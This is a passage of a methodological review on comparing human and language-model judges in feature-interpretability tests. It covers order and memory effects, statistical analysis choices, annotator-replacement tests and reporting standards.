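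To check the regression, Li and Ding collected another 100 batches and measured how often one verdict followed another. Of the 36 observed rates, 34 fell within the regression's 95% prediction intervals, so the regression seems to describe these judges well on this task. It may not fit other judges or tasks.

### Why shuffling can rank items but mislead about groups

If each batch has a new random order, every item appears in much the same mix of contexts over many batches. A better item is more likely to be accepted in any given context, so its average acceptance rate is also higher. Li and Ding prove that the best item will eventually rank first if it is far enough ahead of the second best.

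Comparing two groups is harder because log-odds and probabilities don't rise in proportion. Suppose group A has two proposals with log-odds of −3 and +1, and group B has two with log-odds of −1. The groups have the same average quality on this scale, but A's acceptance rates are 5% and 73%, which average 39%, while B's are both 27%. More shuffling wouldn't remove this difference of 12 percentage points.

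In simulations by Li and Ding, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality, but quality varied much more in one group. A test of average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. The regression's standard test did so between 3.8% and 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When one group was better and both were equally varied, the two methods detected the difference about equally often.

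They also tried both analyses on 30 pairs of statistical terms, 15 linked by an older method and 15 by a newer one. Human assessors had previously favoured the newer method. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts agreed with that result under both analyses. With Claude, only the regression showed a difference. With Gemini, the raw averages significantly favoured the older method, and the regression was inconclusive.

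This is only one example, and Li helped invent the newer method and took part in the human assessment study. Many pairs also got nearly unanimous verdicts. For these pairs, the log-odds depend heavily on small differences near 0% or 100% and on the assumptions that keep the estimates finite.

Williams squares added little. In simulations with six items, they raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge like Claude, but didn't help for a judge like Gemini, whose acceptance rate barely depended on position. They also didn't help when the regression already adjusted for order, and they can't correct the bias in group comparisons. They are therefore most useful for small sets of items and tight budgets.

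### Comparing two sets of features

Average accuracy is biased only as an estimate of average log-odds, which is how Li and Ding define a group's quality. A tester who compares two autoencoders has to decide whether average accuracy or average log-odds matters.

Suppose one autoencoder has two latents with accuracies of 95% and 35%, and another has two latents at 65%. Both average 65%, but the average log-odds are 1.16 for the first and 0.62 for the second. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, which may be a strange way to value interpretability.

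If the tester wants to know how often people can find the intruder, they should choose average accuracy as the measure before seeing the results. They should also report how many latents fall into each accuracy band, because the average doesn't show how these two autoencoders differ.

In repeated trials, people may also learn more about one set of latents than the other, even if the tester shuffles the two sets together. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing only the answers people gave when they first saw each latent, if there are enough of them.

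The margin of error should also reflect the number of latents, because answers on the same latent are not independent evidence about the whole autoencoder. With 56 latents per autoencoder and 15 trials on each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 5 points under the earlier assumptions, compared with 2.3 points if all the answers are treated as independent. One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole latents, and also whole people if each person judged many latents.

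### Testing whether a model can replace people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a direct test of whether a model can replace a human judge, since a high correlation with human ratings doesn't establish that. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

The tester leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the other people. Suppose the model does better on 18 of 100 items, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 62. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well on 80% of items and the person on 82%.

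The model beats this person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because human labels cost more. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, so it can pass while being slightly worse than they are.

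*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used this test in interpretability research. Three graduate students read descriptions of 100 features and, for each one, chose which of three sets of texts was generated by strengthening that feature. With an allowance of 0.15, the model judge beat all three students (p = 0.03).

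The original test suits studies in which the same people judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for studies that spread features over many people. It draws several human answers per item and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the group doesn't fall too far. By default, disagreement may grow by 10%, so an agreement score of 0.60 could fall to 0.56. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% with the best prompt for each.

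Order effects can distort both tests. If people agree with each other partly because they all saw the items in the same order, a model that judges each item in a fresh context could fail just because it doesn't share their bias.

In the intruder task, both tests can also miss that a model detects rules people can't. Suppose a latent follows such a rule. People guess, so any two of them agree about 20% of the time. The model always picks the true intruder, so it also agrees with each person about 20% of the time. It therefore looks like a fair replacement, although it scores 100% on a latent that people can't interpret.

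The tester should therefore also compare people's accuracy with the model's on each latent. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) similarly advise using known answers wherever they exist, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. For ratings, which have no correct answer, they usually prefer comparing the model with one person at a time and averaging the results, rather than comparing it with a majority vote.

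### What a study should report

Two existing checklists cover part of what readers need, but neither has a separate entry for the order of trials. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the explanations and a measure of stability. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe who took part in a human baseline, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's.

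For a study that compares human and model judges of features, the most useful facts are:

- the number of people, features and trials per feature, and how often each person saw the same feature
- how the researchers ordered the trials, and whether everyone had the same order
- what else was in the model's context when it judged each item, including worked examples and other items in the batch
- the average accuracy of each judge, as well as their correlation, with margins of error
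- human accuracy on first-sight trials, separately from later ones

Researchers should also publish a file with one row per answer, giving the judge, feature, passages, activation decile, position in the session, correct slot and chosen slot. Readers can work out the exposure number and previous answer from these columns and fit the regression themselves.

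## Should people and language models be tested with the same memory?

A study that compares how well people and language models recognise features needs to give both the same access to earlier trials, but this isn't necessary if the model only has to predict the scores people would get. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, people could remember earlier trials and the models couldn't, so people's higher scores don't show that they recognise features better.

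### Three questions a human baseline can answer

How much memory each judge should have depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Condition for people | Condition for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Can a judge recognise the feature from one trial? | Each person sees the feature once | Fresh context |
| Can a judge learn the feature over many trials? | Each person sees it a fixed number of times | A transcript of the same number of earlier trials |
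| Can the model's score replace a human score? | One sight or many, depending on the standard the tester has chosen | The condition in which the model will judge the remaining features |

Suppose a latent activates on commas before a contrast, as in "cheap, but sturdy". Someone might guess on the first trial and be right almost every time by the tenth. The latent would be hard to recognise at first but easy to learn. Paulo and Belrose's definition of an interpretable latent doesn't say how many examples a person may see first, so under that definition this latent could be either interpretable or uninterpretable.

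To find out whether a model can replace people, a tester should run it the way it will run on the remaining latents, usually in a fresh context. The model's memory doesn't have to match people's, because its scores only need to predict theirs. If people who have seen each latent 15 times always score 10 points higher than the model, the tester can add 10 points to the model's scores. That correction fails if memory helps with some latents more than others, so the tester should check it on latents not used to estimate it.

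### The argument over matching

The case for matching is that a gap in accuracy otherwise mixes ability with exposure. Let H₀ and H₁ be people's accuracy without and with memory of earlier trials, and M₀ and M₁ the model's. The usual comparison is between people with memory and a model without it:

H₁ − M₀ = (H₀ − M₀) + (H₁ − H₀)

If people score 5 points higher than language models at first sight and gain another 10 from remembering earlier trials, two thirds of their 15-point lead comes from memory.

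Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that researchers should try to control for abilities that only people or only machines can use, including memory and past experience. They build on work by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who recommends that researchers "limit humans like machines". According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone is concerned that a difference in performance between people and machines can come from how researchers give each of them the task rather than from underlying ability.

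An experiment by Cowley and colleagues shows how much the number of examples can matter. They showed 134 people computer-generated nonsense objects, with five images from each of five classes and a single image from a new class. The participants then sorted further objects into the six classes. An image-recognition program did the same task. On the harder trials, the results were:

| Images seen from the class | People | Program |
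|---|---|---|
| Five | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The program was 8 points ahead on classes with five images and 34 points behind on the class with one, so which did better depended on the number of examples. Cowley and colleagues attribute the program's drop to its poor handling of classes with unequal numbers of images, so a current language model might not show a similar drop.

People did about as well with one image as with five, which suggests that extra exposures don't always help. But they had all just looked at the images and could see blurred reminders while answering. A latent with a subtle rule could be much harder to grasp from a single trial.

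The main objection to removing people's memory is that researchers who interpret features usually study many examples of each one. A person who has seen a feature only once is therefore not the natural standard, and would give low scores to features that a researcher could work out in a few minutes. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues gives this objection some support. They ask testers to consider giving people enough time, suitable tools and good incentives, because people who perform below their ability set the human baseline too low.

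This is a good reason not to treat first-sight accuracy as the only standard, but it doesn't justify leaving exposure uncontrolled. Memory built up over a session isn't the natural standard either, because a researcher can look at twenty examples side by side, while a judge has to recall them from among dozens of unrelated trials. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) came closer to a researcher's situation. Its human annotators rated how closely 102 texts resembled a feature's activating examples. The examples appeared next to each text, so the annotators didn't have to remember them.

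A tester who does want people to learn over a session should plan the number of exposures and report it with the results. A study could, for example, report accuracy at the first, fifth and fifteenth exposure. Readers interested in quick recognition could use the first figure, and those interested in what a patient researcher could learn could use the last.

### Two ways to match

Using the same trials for people and models doesn't give them the same memory. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 language models. They describe the trials as matched, and people and models get closely matched instructions, material and response options. But each model prompt contains only the instructions and one trial, whereas a person can remember earlier trials in the session.

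The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers on text experiments. The estimated ceiling, based on how well one half of the participants predicted the other, was 93%. Memory could explain some of that difference, but this kind of comparison can't show how much.

The first way to match memory is to take it away from people by showing each person each feature only once, and to give the model every trial in a fresh context. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as participants, because they may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. Paulo and Belrose used members of their team.

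The second way is to give the model a transcript of its earlier trials. The tester has to decide what goes into it:

- **Which trials.** A transcript with only the current latent's trials tells the model which ones are relevant. People have to work that out for themselves, so a transcript of the whole session is a closer match. If the trials display the latent's number, they should display it to both.
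- **Which answers.** A person may remember their own earlier answers, so the transcript would normally include the model's.
- **Feedback.** Without feedback, neither judge learns whether an answer was right. With feedback, each earlier trial becomes a solved example, so both judges should learn faster.

Feedback also helps judges learn layout cues, so a rise in accuracy would be weaker evidence that they had learned what the latent responds to.

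### A two-by-two experiment

To separate ability from exposure, a study must test both people and a model with and without memory. One practical version would use 50 latents and 50 people, with 60 intruder trials per person. Each person would see three latents ten times each and 30 others once each, with all 60 trials shuffled separately for each person. The tester would rotate the latents across people so that three people see each latent ten times and 30 people see it once.

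The 750 answers from sixth to tenth exposures would measure accuracy with memory, and the 1,650 answers from first exposures would measure accuracy without it. Spreading the latents shown only once over the whole session would let the tester separate the effect of memory from that of general practice. Under the earlier assumptions, this design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. One person's answers on the same latent are not independent, however, so the study would need somewhat more people.

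The tester would run the model on the same 50 sessions twice, once with a fresh context for every trial and once with the session's earlier trials in its context. If a trial takes about 200 tokens, the transcript would reach about 12,000 tokens by the last trial, and the model would process about 18 million tokens of transcript across all 50 sessions. The tester could repeat this several times with many models, so the precision of the experiment would depend mostly on the number of people.

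The table gives some invented results, in percent, and what each would mean:

| People, first sight | People, with memory | Model, fresh context | Model, with transcript | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 | Both learn equally well, and the human lead in the usual comparison comes from exposure |
| 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 | Memory makes no difference, and people recognise features better |
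| 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 | People learn from earlier trials and the model doesn't |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | The model learns from earlier trials and people don't, perhaps because they forget them |
| 50 | 70 | 60 | 80 | The model is better in both conditions, although the usual comparison puts people 10 points ahead |
| 65 | 55 | 50 | 50 | People form wrong theories and keep them |

The result in the fifth row would be the most worrying, because it would undermine Paulo and Belrose's reassurance that models don't rely on patterns people can't find.

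The transcript could also raise the model's accuracy because the model learns about the test rather than the latent. The once-only latents can also be used to check this, because their transcripts contain only trials on other latents. If those transcripts raise accuracy as much as transcripts with repeats do, the model has learned something general, such as a layout cue.

To test whether memory helps people more than the model, the tester would compare H₁ − H₀ with M₁ − M₀. The comparison is easiest to interpret if both judges start at a similar level, because a judge that starts at 90% has little room to improve.

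No published study appears to have run this experiment on features. Researchers usually report only how well people and models agree. In *RouterInterp* (2026), for example, two people and a language model labelled 150 texts to test explanations of "experts", the sub-networks that some language models divide their computation among. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Each of 25 experts had six texts, so a person who labelled all six could have learned about the expert along the way, but readers can't tell from an agreement figure whether that happened.

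### Why equal context need not give equal memory

Even if a person and a model have seen the same trials, they may not remember the same things. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made some human-like errors when asked whether a word had been on a list. They often accepted a related word that hadn't been there, as a person might accept "sleep" after reading "bed", "rest" and "dream". But when they had to reproduce the list, they did so almost perfectly.

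At the fiftieth trial, a model with a transcript can probably look up the exact wording of the third, while a person may remember only a theme, if that. If the model gained more from earlier trials than people did, it might just have had a better record of them. A tester could narrow this difference by letting people scroll back through their own earlier trials. Cowley and colleagues used their blurred reminder images because they didn't want limits on working memory to affect the comparison.

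People and models may also differ in which trials influence them most. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models long lists in which the value of each of 46 categories changed repeatedly. For example, "visual art" might be paired first with impressionism and later with baroque. The models had to give either the first or the latest value for each category.

When each category had appeared 300 times, the models recalled the first value 25% of the time and the latest value only 3% of the time. All 39 models did better overall on first values than on latest ones, so old information disrupted memory of new information more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj tested no people, but they cite earlier research showing that new information usually disrupts old information more in comparable human experiments.

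The difference between first-value and latest-value scores varied widely between models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 178 and 170. The individual scores need some caution because GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, although its accuracy on the longest lists was 38% and o1's was 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring formula.

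One likely reason for the preference is that these models process text from left to right, so every later token can draw on the earliest ones. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two small models to recall lists. The model that processed the list strictly in order recalled the beginning especially well, while the one that could read the whole list in both directions showed no such advantage.

If this preference carries over to feature tests, a model with a transcript might keep a wrong first theory, such as "news about organisations" for the job-leaving latent, longer than a person would.

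The effect could easily be much smaller in a feature test. Each new value in Chattaraj and Raj's lists replaced the last one, whereas trials on the same latent mostly point to the same theme. Ten exposures are also far fewer than 300. Confusing one category with another accounted for less than 1% of the models' errors, so a transcript that mixes many latents may not cause much confusion if each trial shows which latent it concerns.

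The order of the trials can also affect how much people learn from them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which people studied 9 of 25 combinations of colour and animal. They generalised better to new combinations when they studied all the examples of one colour and then all those of one animal (or the reverse) than when the examples were mixed. Interleaving trials on different latents might therefore make the latents' rules harder for people to learn, but perhaps not for models. A study that gives people and models memory should use the same order for both, and ideally test more than one kind of order.

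### Order effects in people and models on the same task

The most direct comparison of order effects comes from legal judgement. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland. Each case had a section that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and they varied which came first. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The human ratings came from an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

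In half of the conditions, the judge also gave a rating after the first section. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating section came last:

| Judge | One final rating | Rating after each section |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to whatever they read last, but the effect was much smaller for GPT-5.2. The effects are differences between raw averages, and each condition had a slightly different mix of cases, so small differences between the figures don't mean much. The results also come from only six cases, however many times the models judged them.

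The models' preference for recent evidence seems to conflict with Chattaraj and Raj's results, where early information had more influence. But the tasks are very different, since weighing two sides of a case doesn't require retrieving the latest of many values. People aren't consistent across tasks either. As *On Psychology of AI* (2025) recounts, Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people who read a list of someone's traits were influenced more by the earlier ones. A tester can't assume that either kind of judge always favours the beginning or the end.

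Changing the instructions didn't reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but the same instruction made no clear difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points.

People and models also had unequal memory in this study. Each person judged about six cases, so one case could have affected their view of the next, while the models judged each case in a separate session. People also read the cases in Polish, while the models read them in English. Bessis and colleagues say that testing people and models under fully equivalent conditions remains an open problem.

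Within a case, however, the model's first rating stayed in its context and changed its final rating. Giving an earlier rating raised GPT-4o's final rating by 0.70 points when the incriminating section came first and by 1.27 points when it came last. For people, it lowered the final rating by 0.54 points in the first order and raised it by 0.39 points in the second. So an earlier answer affected the model and people differently.

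A transcript of intruder trials would also contain the model's earlier answers, and these could change its later ones even if it had learned nothing about the latent. Bessis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the shift they observed came from the earlier rating or just from being asked an extra question, and they suggest asking a neutral question in place of the rating. In a feature test, the tester could run the model with two versions of the transcript, one with its earlier answers and one with only the passages.
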